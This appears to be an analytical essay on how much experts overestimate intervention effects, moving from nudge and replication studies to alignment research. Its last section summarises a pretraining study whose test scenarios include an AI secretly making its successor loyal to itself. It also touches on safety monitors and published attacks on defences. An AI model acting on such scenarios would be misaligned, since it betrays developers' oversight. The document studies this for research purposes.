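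The gym forecasters couldn't predict which nudges would work best, either, though Collins thinks it is too early to conclude much. Each forecaster saw only three nudges, so each nudge got about five forecasts from practitioners, and nobody compared more than two of the four nudges about other people's habits. One nudge paid 725 Amazon points, worth 52 cents, for each planned workout, and another paid 300 points, worth $1.08. Forecasters expected the first to work better, perhaps because they compared points rather than money. The experiment itself couldn't rank the nudges well, because with only about 1,000 people per nudge, it could statistically distinguish just 13 of the 53 from any other nudge.

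In the second megastudy, in autumn 2020, researchers randomly assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients to one of 22 sets of text messages encouraging a flu shot, or to no message. All 22 sets raised vaccination rates. Bowen reports that 24 professors and graduate students, most at leading business schools, forecast an average increase of 4.5 percentage points, and that the actual increase was 2.1 points. The inflation factor is 2.1, just past the point where, by the doubling rule, the zero baseline does better than the forecasts. The forecasters' risk was 64.24 and the baseline's was 4.80.

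The rule beat the experts even though it was wrong about all 22 messages. But a forecaster who predicted 2.1 for every message would have done much better, scoring about 0.4 instead of 4.80. About 4.4 of the rule's score is the square of the average effect, and the other 0.4 comes from differences between messages.

Collins's account of this study conflicts with Bowen's. Collins says the scientists underestimated the average increase in vaccination by around 25%, while a group of laypeople got it about right. He also says the laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the actual vaccination rates, and the scientists' forecasts had none. The two accounts may summarise the same answers differently. The forecasters predicted a vaccination rate for each group, including the control group, so an analyst can compute the increase in percentage points or as a percentage of the forecast control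 rate. A few extreme answers could also pull a mean far above the median. Bowen's 95% interval for the bias runs from 0.33 to 5.90 people per hundred. The flu study is therefore weak evidence about how much scientists overestimate, though it is good evidence that their individual forecasts vary wildly.

The third study is the most informative of the three because it covers many different behaviours. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomised trials from two US "nudge units", which apply behavioural science to government services. The trials covered 243 nudges and more than 23 million people. In one trial, an email urged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan, and in another, a city sent postcards asking residents to fix up their homes. The units kept a record of every trial, so the data include failures as well as successes.

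Bowen analysed forecasts from 237 people in universities, non-profits, government agencies and nudge units, each of whom predicted the results of 14 randomly chosen trials. They expected the average nudge to raise the target behaviour by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual average was 1.61. Their risk, a measure of prediction error, was 54.59, compared with 7.48 for predicting no effect in every trial.

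One naive baseline, the average effect in published trials, would not have beaten the individual forecasters. DellaVigna and Linos found an average effect of 8.7 points in nudge trials from academic journals, compared with 1.4 in their own analysis of the nudge units' trials. Someone who predicted the published average would have been about 7 points too high, with a risk of about 55, roughly the same as the individual forecasters. The forecasts of the average nudge-unit effect in DellaVigna and Linos's draft had a median of 4 points and a mean of 5.8, so people were already discounting the published results, but by too little.

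### What averaging can and can't fix

Splitting squared error into bias and noise shows that the three groups erred in different ways. The table gives Bowen's risk figures and the square of his average bias. Each row has its own units, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Average forecast | Average effect | Inflation factor | Forecasters' risk | Zero baseline's risk | Squared average bias |
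| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gym nudges (weekly visits) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.02 | 0.03 | 5.38 (89% of risk) |
| Flu texts (people per 100) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 | 5.81 (9%) |
| Nudge units (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 | 3.1 | 54.59 | 7.48 | 11.36 (21%) |

In the gym study, nearly everyone overestimated by a similar amount, so averaging their forecasts would reduce the risk only slightly. If everything apart from the squared bias were independent noise, averaging five practitioners would cut the risk only from 6.0 to about 5.5. In the flu study, averaging all 24 forecasters would cut the risk from 64 to about 8. Averaging the roughly 26 forecasts for each nudge-unit trial would cut the risk from 55 to about 13.

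Even so, the averaged forecasts would do worse than the zero baseline, because averaging doesn't remove the bias, and in all three studies the squared average bias alone exceeds the baseline's risk. In the flu study the difference is small (5.81 against 4.80) and the interval around the bias is wide, so the average of a large group of such forecasters might well have beaten the baseline. The results for the other two studies look secure.

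This calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that a group can forecast too high for some interventions and too low for others. Suppose two nudges have true effects of 0 and 4 points, and the group's average forecast is 2 for both. The average bias is zero, but the group is off by 2 points on each nudge, and asking more people won't help. Some of the 79% of risk that remains in the nudge-unit study is probably error of this kind, so the estimates above for averaged forecasts are too optimistic. A small part of the risk comes from uncertainty about the true effects (the oracle's risk in that study is 1.13).

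The split also does not explain why the forecasts were too high. If everyone who forecast the gym results misread the unit in the same way, the error would count as bias, even though a clearer question would have removed it.

### Economists and the key-pressing task

The experts look best in Bowen's fourth study, and DellaVigna and Pope, who originally ran it, drew a much more favourable conclusion from it than he did. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), they paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, each with about 550 workers. Some workers earned money for their points, some earned it for a charity or received it weeks later, and some got only psychological encouragement, such as a comparison with other workers.

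The researchers contacted 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists, and 208 completed all the forecasts. These forecasters first saw the average scores for three versions of the experiment (no payment, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points), then predicted the average scores for the other 15. The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores. It missed them by an average of 5% of the typical score, while individual experts missed by 8% on average. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

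Bowen compared the same forecasts with a rule that draws straight lines between the three results the experts saw to predict the score for any other payment. The rule assumes that workers care only about the expected payment, so a delay, a gamble or a comparison with other people makes no difference. A "selfish" version assumes that workers place no value on money for charity, and an "altruistic" version assumes that they value it as much as their own pay. The experts' risk was 49,884, compared with 49,865 for the selfish rule and 34,639 for the altruistic rule. Neither rule's risk differs from the experts' by a statistically significant amount.

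Both findings can be right, because Bowen scored individuals and DellaVigna and Pope's strongest result is about the group. Five per cent of a typical score is roughly 100 points, so if the group's average forecast missed every version by that much, its squared error would be about 10,000. Uneven misses would raise that figure, but it would have to more than triple to match the altruistic rule's squared error. The average of 208 experts probably beat both rules, and one expert chosen at random did about as well as the selfish rule.

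The experts still overestimated the psychological effects. They expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce scores by 71 points, but it reduced them by 25. Bowen sorted the versions into eight categories and found that the experts overestimated the effect in every one, by an average of 67 points. Only three of the overestimates are statistically significant, those for the loss of motivation that small payments can cause, the effect of delay, and the effects of social preferences such as concern for charity.

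Several features of the task probably helped. The versions ranged from no pay to substantial pay, so their effects varied much more than those of 53 weak nudges at a gym. Forecasters could tell from the three known scores roughly what numbers to expect. The versions were also easy to compare because they differed by about one paragraph of instructions. A researcher who forecasts the effect of a new safety technique from earlier results on the same model and test would be in a similar position, while one who has only read papers about other models would be closer to the forecasters in the nudge-unit study.

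Ranking was easier than predicting amounts. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, for experts as well as for undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. Combining the rankings within a group raised the correlation to 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers. The online workers' forecasts were often far too high or too low across the board, which makes the predicted amounts wrong but doesn't change their order.

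Under the simple Gaussian model from Bansal and colleagues, a correlation of 0.77 means that choosing the group's top-ranked idea achieves, on average, 77% of the possible gain. The experts' average forecast would therefore be very useful for picking a treatment to test, even though the experts exaggerated the effects of delay and charity.

### Forecasts of which studies will replicate

In the fifth study, experts judged published results from their own field. Researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments from leading journals. For 44 of these, 76 psychology professors and graduate students estimated the probability that the experiment would replicate, meaning that the new experiment would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Their average estimate was 54%, while Bowen estimates that the average study had a 32% chance of replicating.

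The psychologists' Brier score was 0.31, the same as that of a rule that assumes all published psychology findings are false. The rule gives each study a 2.5% chance of replicating, because a nonexistent effect will still produce a significant result in the right direction that often. The psychologists did significantly worse than answering "50%" every time, which scored 0.25, and a regression on the original effect sizes, which scored 0.23, though the regression had the unfair advantage of using the replication data.

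Their forecasts were still informative. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools expert forecasts of 103 findings from four replication projects, including this one. The experts answered surveys and also traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell bets on whether each finding will replicate and the price serves as a probability. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) reports that the forecasts were right about 66% of the time in surveys and 73% in markets. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reports that their correlation with outcomes was 0.47 for surveys and 0.54 for markets.

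An accuracy of 66% is weak evidence of skill. If only 32% of studies replicate, as in Bowen's estimate for the psychology project, always predicting failure would be right 68% of the time. This comparison is rough because more studies may have replicated in the other projects, but "better than a coin toss" is a low standard when one outcome is much more common. The correlations are more convincing, because giving every study the same probability wouldn't rank them at all. Psychologists were moderately able to tell stronger findings from weaker ones, but they overestimated how many would replicate.

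### A hundred projects on one platform

With only five studies, one odd result like the gym study's can matter a lot. A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict what their studies will find. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts for them, and 66 of the projects have results.

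On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast was "quite predictive of the actual treatment effect", so studies with higher forecasts tended to find larger effects. In a thread about the paper, Vivalt (2025) advises researchers, funders and policymakers to collect forecasts and then shrink the predicted effect sizes by about half.

Halving can be the best correction even when forecasts are unbiased, so this does not necessarily mean that the forecasts were twice too high on average. Suppose two interventions each have a true effect of 6 points. If the forecast is 12 for both, halving makes it perfect. If the forecasts are 12 and 0, they are right on average, but halving them still reduces the mean squared error from 36 to 18. The best multiplier corrects for bias and error in individual forecasts together.

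The multiplier does say something about the zero baseline, however. Multiply every forecast X by a number c, and let μ be the true effect. The expected squared error is

E[(cX − μ)²] = c²E[X²] − 2cE[Xμ] + E[μ²]

The score is a parabola in c, symmetric about its lowest point. The raw forecasts are at c = 1 and the zero baseline is at c = 0, so they have the same score if the lowest point is at c = 1/2. This extends the doubling rule to forecasts with any mixture of bias and noise. In both examples above, the raw forecasts and the zero baseline each score 36.

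If Vivalt's "about half" is the multiplier that minimises squared error, the platform's raw forecasts do about as well as predicting no effect, and the halved forecasts do better than both. This is only a rough inference, because the paper may have used a different criterion, and the platform's own summary recommends shrinking forecasts towards "realistic benchmarks", which needn't be zero. But it fits the rest of the evidence, in which forecasts are poor when taken literally and useful after a correction.

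Evans and colleagues reach a similar middle position from 104 papers covering more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. For pairs of policies tested on the same outcome, they checked how often forecasts picked the better one. Some ways of combining forecasts did better than random guessing, and Evans and colleagues describe performance in some tasks as weak to moderate.

One of their examples shows that experts can also underestimate an effect. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and recorded how many the recipients tried to return. The rate was 39% for wallets with no money and 66% for wallets with $94, so the money raised it by 27 points. Economists had predicted 69% and 66%, an effect of −3 points. Because they got the direction wrong, their squared error was 900, compared with 729 for a baseline that predicts no effect.

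*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast social trends rather than the effects of interventions. The teams received historical data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and made monthly forecasts over a year. The first tournament had 86 teams and 359 forecasts. The second, six months later, had 120 teams and 546 forecasts and let teams update with new data. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. Faith in one's own interventions can't explain this result, so the errors in the nudge studies may partly reflect how hard human behaviour is to predict. That difficulty would make forecasts noisy, but it wouldn't bias them towards large effects.

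### Experience, expertise and new evidence

Conventional expertise hardly helps people predict experimental results. In the key-pressing study, full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Having written a paper on the topic made no difference, and PhD students did at least as well as the experts. *SSC Journal Club* gives the average errors in points: 169 for experts, 171 for PhD students, 187 for undergraduates, 198 for MBA students, 271 for online workers and about 416 for random guesses. Averaging the predictions of five undergraduates reduced the error to 115, much lower than a single expert's and almost identical to the 114 for five experts.

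In the platform data, DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the study's field did not make academics more accurate.

Experience of running trials looks more promising. Bowen divided the forecasters in the nudge-unit study by how many nudge trials they had run. Those who had run none overestimated effects by about 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.9 points for those who had run one to five and 2.2 points for those who had run more than five. Overestimation fell with experience, but no two groups differ significantly, so the trend could be chance. The most experienced group still overestimated by a statistically significant amount, with an implied average forecast of about 3.8 points for effects that averaged 1.6.

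Experienced forecasters might still beat the zero baseline if their forecasts were averaged. Their bias is 2.2, and its square, 4.8, is less than the baseline's risk of 7.48. The baseline's risk is that high because the trials' true effects varied a lot, and always predicting zero captures none of that variation. Experienced forecasters would beat the baseline if they could also tell which trials would do better. If they gave the same forecast for every trial, their risk would be about 9.7, which is worse than the baseline's.

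DellaVigna and Linos are more positive, describing nudge practitioners as "almost perfectly calibrated". The practitioners' median forecast was 1.95 points, and the actual average effect was 1.4. By the doubling rule, that forecast comfortably beats the zero baseline because it is well under 2.8. This result may be compatible with Bowen's, since he grouped people by the number of trials they had run rather than by job, and averaged their forecasts rather than taking the median. The mean forecast across everyone in DellaVigna and Linos's draft is well above the median, which is what a minority of very high forecasts would produce. In a group like this, the median forecast of people who run trials for a living is probably more realistic than the mean forecast of everyone available.

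Past accuracy predicts how well someone will forecast better than their credentials do. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether people who did well on one simple version of the key-pressing task also did well on the others. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on the first version were about 30 points more accurate on the rest, while for experts the gain was only 9 points. By combining such signs of skill, the researchers identified a top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students who beat the academic experts by 15%. On the prediction platform, a paid panel of regular forecasters also did better than other users, but users who merely returned frequently did not.

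In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, forecasters who reported more confidence were less accurate. Vivalt attributes this to some people being habitually overconfident and also forecasting badly. Each person's more confident forecasts do tend to be slightly better than their less confident ones. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, however, more confident PhD students, MBA students and online workers were more accurate.

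A trial in Pakistan provides the most direct test of whether bad news lowers people's forecasts. Provincial politicians in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa recorded phone messages for their constituents, some with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The researchers measured whether the calls changed people's opinion of the politician and the government, or their willingness to hold politicians to account. A pilot with 1,200 households found no effect, and the full trial later found none either.

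Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked 280 academics, graduate students and policy staff to predict the full trial's results, and offered a payment for the most accurate forecasts. They randomly varied when people learned that there had been a pilot. At some point they told everyone that the pilot's results were null and let them revise their forecasts. The average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. Knowing about the pilot made no significant difference, and forecasts remained too optimistic even among people who had seen the null results. People who did not claim expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts as the researchers had expected, but self-described experts barely changed theirs.

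Some of this may be because researchers don't usually expand a programme that failed its pilot, so forecasters could reasonably assume that the researchers had fixed whatever went wrong. Ahrenshop and colleagues considered this possibility when they planned the study, but only for the forecasts of how many people would answer the calls. Forecasters guessed that just over half of households would pick up, which was about 25 points too low, and that just over half of those would answer the question, which was about 25 points too high.

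It is also a single trial with almost no effect, so a forecast of zero was bound to do well, and "five times" is a ratio to a very small number. The finding about experts is more worrying, because the people who claimed to know the subject best made the least use of the null pilot result, which is about the clearest warning a forecaster can get.

Bowen's remedy is to start with a pessimistic default and move away from it only for specific reasons. The default would be no effect for nudges and a one-in-three chance of replicating for published psychology findings. He concedes that these defaults are wrong, but they are closer to the truth than the forecasts he scored.

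## Why forecasters inflate effects, and whether alignment researchers would

Whether alignment researchers need a similarly pessimistic default depends on why the behavioural scientists' forecasts were too high. Bowen suggests four causes: a field attracts people who believe in its methods, they mostly read about successes, they want their own work to matter, and they think about the treatment while forgetting everything else that affects the outcome. His data can't separate these causes, but each would make different people too optimistic, and other studies provide evidence about some of those predictions.

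### Who enters the field

Bowen points out that behavioural science may weed out people who judge the field accurately, whereas economists often expect markets to remove those with poor judgement. A student who thinks most psychology findings are false is unlikely to spend five years studying psychology on a small stipend, and a nudge unit may prefer not to hire someone who thinks nudges don't work.

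If Bowen is right, experts should be more optimistic than outsiders, and new PhD students should be about as optimistic as professors. They should also be optimistic about the whole field's methods, not just their own. A direct test would compare people who joined the field with similar people who considered it and went elsewhere, but he cites no such test.

### Published successes

Journals prefer significant results, so anyone who learns about a field from its journals will tend to think its methods work better than they do. DellaVigna and Linos found strong signs of selective publication in nudge research. In the published papers, results that just reached statistical significance were over four times as common as results that just missed it. They estimate that researchers write up and publish only about 10% of trials with no significant result. Correcting for this selection cut the average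 published effect from 8.7 percentage points to 3.2, although the corrected figure is uncertain.

Small trials make the problem worse. The median published nudge was tested on 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the nudge units. A typical published trial could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more, so the trials that reached significance tended to report large effects.

If this explanation is right, people who read the literature but run few trials should make the most inflated forecasts. The nudge practitioners' more realistic forecasts fit this, because 87% of the two units' trials had never appeared in a paper, and people who work in such units see the failures. Outsiders who read nothing might not be biased in either direction. But Bowen thinks the little research that reaches the public probably gives an inflated impression too. His example is a TED talk on the benefits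 of "power posing", which had 64 million views by May 2022. Later studies found no tangible benefits.

Selective publication can't be the whole explanation, though. Ahrenshop and colleagues found that between a third and a half of the randomised trials in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2021 reported no significant main effect. Most of their forecasters were political scientists, who had presumably seen plenty of these null results, yet they were still far too optimistic about the phone messages in Pakistan.

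### The winner's curse

Published effects can be too high even if nobody hides a failed study. When researchers try several versions of a technique and report the best one, the version that scores best is often the one whose effect was overestimated most. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for something of uncertain value is often the person who overestimated it most.

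Suppose they test K variants with true effects μ₁ to μ_K. Each measurement Y is right on average but includes some noise. If they report the largest measurement, then

E[largest Y] ≥ largest μ ≥ E[true effect of the reported variant]

The first inequality holds because the largest measurement is always at least as high as the truly best variant's measurement, whose average is the largest μ. The second holds because no variant's true effect can exceed the largest μ. The reported effect is therefore too high on average whenever noise can change which variant has the highest measurement.

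For example, suppose a team tests twenty variants of a steering method. Each variant's true effect is to cut flattery by 5 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 4 points. The largest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring variant will appear to cut flattery by about 5 + 1.87 × 4, or 12.5 points. With five variants, the best score would average 9.7 points, and with a hundred it would average 15. A forecaster who predicts a true effect of 12.5 points will be off by 7.5, while the zero baseline, which predicts no effect, will be off by only 5.

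The shrinkage formula from the section on scoring corrects this. The twenty measurements will average about 5, with a standard deviation of about 4, which is what noise alone would produce. The estimated variance of the true effects is therefore about zero, and the formula pulls every estimate back to about 5.

If the variants' true effects differ, shrinkage leaves the winner with some of its lead. Suppose the true effects average 5 points with a standard deviation of 3. The measurements then have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of them averages 14.3 points. The formula keeps 36% of the distance from the mean, which gives 8.4 points, and this matches the winner's true effect on average. The team was right to pick that variant, but its measured effect is about 6 points too high on average.

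A reader who sees only the winning result can't do this calculation, because it requires the other nineteen results. The team can either publish all twenty or retest the winner on new prompts. In the first example, the effect would fall from 12.5 points to about 5 in the retest, even though nobody had been dishonest.

The curse also affects researchers' own forecasts. Suppose a researcher makes unbiased forecasts of the effects of twenty ideas, with errors of about 4 points, and works on the idea with the highest forecast. If all twenty ideas would actually achieve 5 points, the forecast for the chosen one will average 12.5 points. So researchers who aren't generally optimistic can still be too optimistic about their own projects, because they chose the ones that looked best to them.

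### Wanting the work to succeed

Motivated reasoning means believing something partly because you want it to be true. Bowen suggests that behavioural scientists want their work to be effective, and that this desire also affects what they read. Motivated reasoning should most influence people's forecasts for their own methods.

The best evidence on how people forecast their own work comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead researchers of newly registered trials how likely their trial was to get a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment. For the 104 trials with known results, the average forecast was 59.6%, but 43.3% succeeded. The researchers' Brier score was 0.25, the same as if they had forecast 50% for every trial. They had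 some ability to tell which trials would succeed, since a successful trial had about a 76% chance of having received a higher forecast than a failed one.

The same researchers were much more optimistic about running their trials. On average they gave their trials a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time, but 43% recruited enough and 13% finished on time. Wanting a drug to work doesn't explain why someone would underestimate how long a trial takes, so some of the optimism probably comes from a general tendency to expect plans to go well. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and nobody else forecast the same trials. The results therefore can't show whether the researchers were more optimistic than their colleagues would have been, or whether motivated reasoning or the winner's curse was responsible.

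The Pakistan trial is a little more suggestive. The self-described experts had no direct stake in it, so their reluctance to lower their forecasts may mean they were attached to the general approach.

### Forgetting everything else

The last of Bowen's causes should affect everyone. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls people's habit of judging from whatever is in front of them "what you see is all there is". One gym nudge was to tell members that they were "gritty". A forecaster who reads about this thinks about how it might motivate people, and not about the work schedules, moods, diets and weather that will also affect how often they go to the gym over the next four weeks.

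*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* compared text-message reminders to get a COVID-19 booster with similar reminders that also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy. Both behavioural scientists and laypeople expected the free rides to work better, but the basic reminder raised vaccination by 1.01 percentage points and the free-ride version by 0.97. It is easy to imagine a free ride helping, but it does nothing for someone who doesn't want the vaccine or can already get to the pharmacy easily.

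In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to forecast the effects of seven messages promoting masks. The original experiment had found no evidence that any of them worked. All three groups overestimated the effects, and the laypeople were the least accurate. Laypeople also gave the highest forecasts in the gym study, though by one account they did better than scientists in the flu study.

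These results suggest that expertise is not the main source of the inflation, since people outside the field often overestimate effects too. But outsiders may do so because they don't know how large a typical effect is on an unfamiliar scale, while experts may do so because they believe in the method.

Experience seems to help somewhat, but Bowen's most experienced nudge researchers still had a bias larger than their advantage over the novices. He suggests that learning from experience may only partly overcome the four causes.

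People who estimate effect sizes by intuition can make a related mistake, forgetting that the average includes everyone the treatment does little or nothing for. Gelman and colleagues discount intuitive effect sizes for this reason. In one of their medical examples, some patients will live with or without the treatment, some will die either way, and the treatment saves only the rest. The average effect on survival is the share of patients it saves.

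Harmful prompts can be divided in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts without any intervention and complies with another 25 even with it. The intervention can improve the outcome only for the remaining 15, so it can raise the refusal rate by at most 15 percentage points. If it also makes the model comply with 3 prompts that it used to refuse, the net increase is 12 points. A researcher who has watched the technique fix many bad answers has been looking mainly at those 15 prompts.

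Gelman and colleagues asked three researchers to describe who would benefit most and least from a treatment before settling on an average effect. All three liked the exercise. It left one researcher's estimate unchanged and gave another a figure he found implausible. The interviews can't show whether the exercise makes forecasts more accurate, because there were no results to compare the forecasts with.

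### What alignment researchers seem to expect

Selection into AI safety looks different because many people join out of fear. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Safety researchers averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. There were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, but the difference is large. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop also found in their survey that alignment researchers are more prone to negative emotion than the general population, and they suggest this may be part of what draws people to the field.

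Alignment researchers can be pessimistic about AI in general without making low forecasts for particular techniques. Someone can believe that advanced AI will probably escape human control and still expect a new monitor to catch 90% of bad behaviour in next month's test. Fear might lead researchers to look for ways a technique could fail, which would lower their forecasts, or to hope harder that it works, which would raise them.

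People may also leave the field if they are very optimistic or very pessimistic about safety techniques. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and there was "no point" in more speculative work. Someone who thought no technique could work would have just as little reason to stay. The people who remain may therefore be those who think existing methods are inadequate but that their own research will help.

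Such opinions can change quickly. Transformer also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His optimism is about the overall outcome, and could come from a better opinion of existing techniques or from a belief that the problem was never as hard as he had thought.

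Surveys of researchers' favourite topics don't show whether they overestimate their interventions. Berg and colleagues' respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Berg and colleagues suspect this is because progress in these areas is tangible and measurable. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, found similar preferences in interviews with 17 safety experts, all of whom were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. But an evaluation doesn't make a model safer, and wanting more of them may reflect doubt about existing techniques.

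*Expert Survey* (2025) comes closer by asking how tractable various research areas are, meaning how feasible it is to make progress on them. "Control mechanisms for untrusted models", which is close to monitoring, averaged 4.25 out of 5 across four raters, and applying interpretability methods averaged 4 across seven. The survey published rankings only for the areas with the highest combined scores for importance and tractability, so the winner's curse applies to its results too. Some areas with only three or four ratings probably made the list because a few enthusiasts happened to rate them. And a tractable area can still produce techniques with small effects.

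### Would the same causes operate in alignment?

The winner's curse should be at least as strong in alignment as in behavioural science. Researchers often test techniques they invented themselves, and they choose the model, the benchmark and the strength of the intervention. Testing five versions of a method on four benchmarks gives them twenty chances to get an impressive number. If the failures go unpublished, other researchers will base their expectations on the successes. Re-tests, covered in the next section, suggest that published safety effects often shrink.

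However, AI safety also has a strong tradition of publishing failures, borrowed from computer security. Breaking a well-known defence makes a successful paper, whereas a finding that a well-known nudge doesn't work may be hard to publish. Someone who reads about broken defences as well as new ones should be less optimistic than someone who reads only about new ones.

Papers about attacks also have a winner's curse. If a team tries twenty attacks and reports the one that succeeded most often, noise will make the defence look somewhat worse than it is. (A real attacker would also try many attacks, so the best one is still the right one to worry about.) Published results on attacks and defences can therefore be biased in opposite directions, and whether a reader overestimates or underestimates defences will depend on which kind of paper they read more of.

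Quick experiments should help as well. A nudge researcher may wait months for a result, while an alignment researcher can often learn within a day or so that an idea doesn't work. But this teaches good forecasting only if researchers remember what they predicted and the tests are big enough. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a pilot trial with 100 patients in each group, in which 94% of treated patients survive, compared with 90% of the others. The estimated benefit is 4 points with a standard error of 4, so the true effect could easily be zero or twice as large. If it is really 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many people as the pilot result would suggest. A quick test on 100 prompts can mislead an alignment researcher in the same way, though a bigger test is easy to run.

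Fast feedback also comes mostly from the developers' own tests. Researchers can learn from it how a technique affects a familiar benchmark on a familiar model, but not how well it will work against an attacker who adapts or on a much more capable model. Bowen's fourth cause, forgetting about other influences, should likewise distort forecasts of benchmark results less than forecasts of how a safeguard performs in use, because a benchmark with fixed prompts has little of the everyday disruption that weakens a nudge.

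If alignment researchers do overestimate their interventions, they may all err in the same direction. Some of McLean's interviewees named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the AI safety community's mistakes. People who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same errors, which averaging their forecasts won't remove.

There is a good case for expecting some inflation in alignment research, because the winner's curse requires only noise and selection, and the field has both. The case for inflation as large as in the nudge studies is much weaker, because feedback is faster in alignment and critics have more incentive to publish.

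### Telling the explanations apart

Alignment researchers could be too optimistic about the whole field's methods or only about their own. Which of these we should expect depends on the cause, as the table shows.

| Cause | Own methods compared with colleagues' methods | Alignment researchers compared with other machine-learning researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believers join the field | Similar inflation | More inflation, or less if fear brings in sceptics |
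| Reading about successes | Less for own methods, because researchers have seen their own failures | More among people who read mostly about new defences |
| Motivated reasoning | More for own methods | More, if they identify with the field |
| Choosing the projects that look best | More for own methods | Similar, for methods that neither group chose |
| Forgetting other influences | Similar | Similar, or less with experience |

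The most useful comparison would have three groups forecast the same interventions: the people who developed each one, other alignment researchers, and machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety. Suppose a technique cuts harmful answers by 5 points on a held-out test. If its developers forecast 15 points and both other groups forecast 10, then 5 points of the developers' error are specific to people forecasting their own method. People outside the field share the other 5, which would suggest a general cause, such as forgetting other influences. If the outside researchers forecast 5 while other alignment researchers forecast 10, selection into the field or its literature would better explain those 5 points.

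This comparison can't separate motivated reasoning from the winner's curse, since both make developers too optimistic about their own methods. An experiment with random assignment could separate them. Researchers would forecast the effects of ten ideas, each be randomly assigned one to develop, and forecast all ten again before seeing any results. Random assignment doesn't select for ideas that a researcher had overestimated, so if forecasts rise only for the assigned ideas, the likely reason is that researchers now want those ideas to work.

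## How refusal training, steering and monitoring perform when re-tested

For scoring forecasts, a re-test with new questions, a more realistic situation or a plain prompt for comparison is a better guide to a technique's true effect than the figures in its developers' own paper. The re-test ratio is the re-tested effect divided by the reported effect. A ratio of 1 means the re-test found the full reported effect, while a negative ratio means the technique made things worse or did worse than the simple alternative. By the doubling rule, a forecast equal to the reported figure is less accurate than a forecast of no effect whenever the ratio is below 0.5.

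### Safety training on new topics

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about AI systems that misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the models misbehave too, and whether training on text about well-behaved AI would help. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

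The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents about similar scenarios, with about 2,800 per question. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

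On the covered questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the treated model 9%, an effect of 36 percentage points. On the held-out questions, the rates were 40% and 6%, an effect of 34 points. The re-test ratio (34/36) is 0.94, so almost none of the effect depended on the model having seen the topic.

Two other versions changed differently in the re-test, so no single discount would have predicted all three results. Filtering out most text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set of questions and by 18 on the held-out set. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set but made no difference on the held-out set.

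This held-out test is fairly easy. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so only the topics were new. Picking the better of two listed actions is also easier than behaving well throughout a long task. The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it may reflect a lack of preference more than a consistent tendency to misbehave.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the effect survives the further training that companies give a model before release. They gave all their models the same version of this training, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the treated model 9%, a difference of 25 points, or 0.69 of the original effect. The treated model's rate was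 the same as before, so the effect shrank because the ordinary model had improved. Testing an intervention on an unfinished model overstates its benefit by including some improvements that standard training would have made anyway, and a forecaster has to allow for that.

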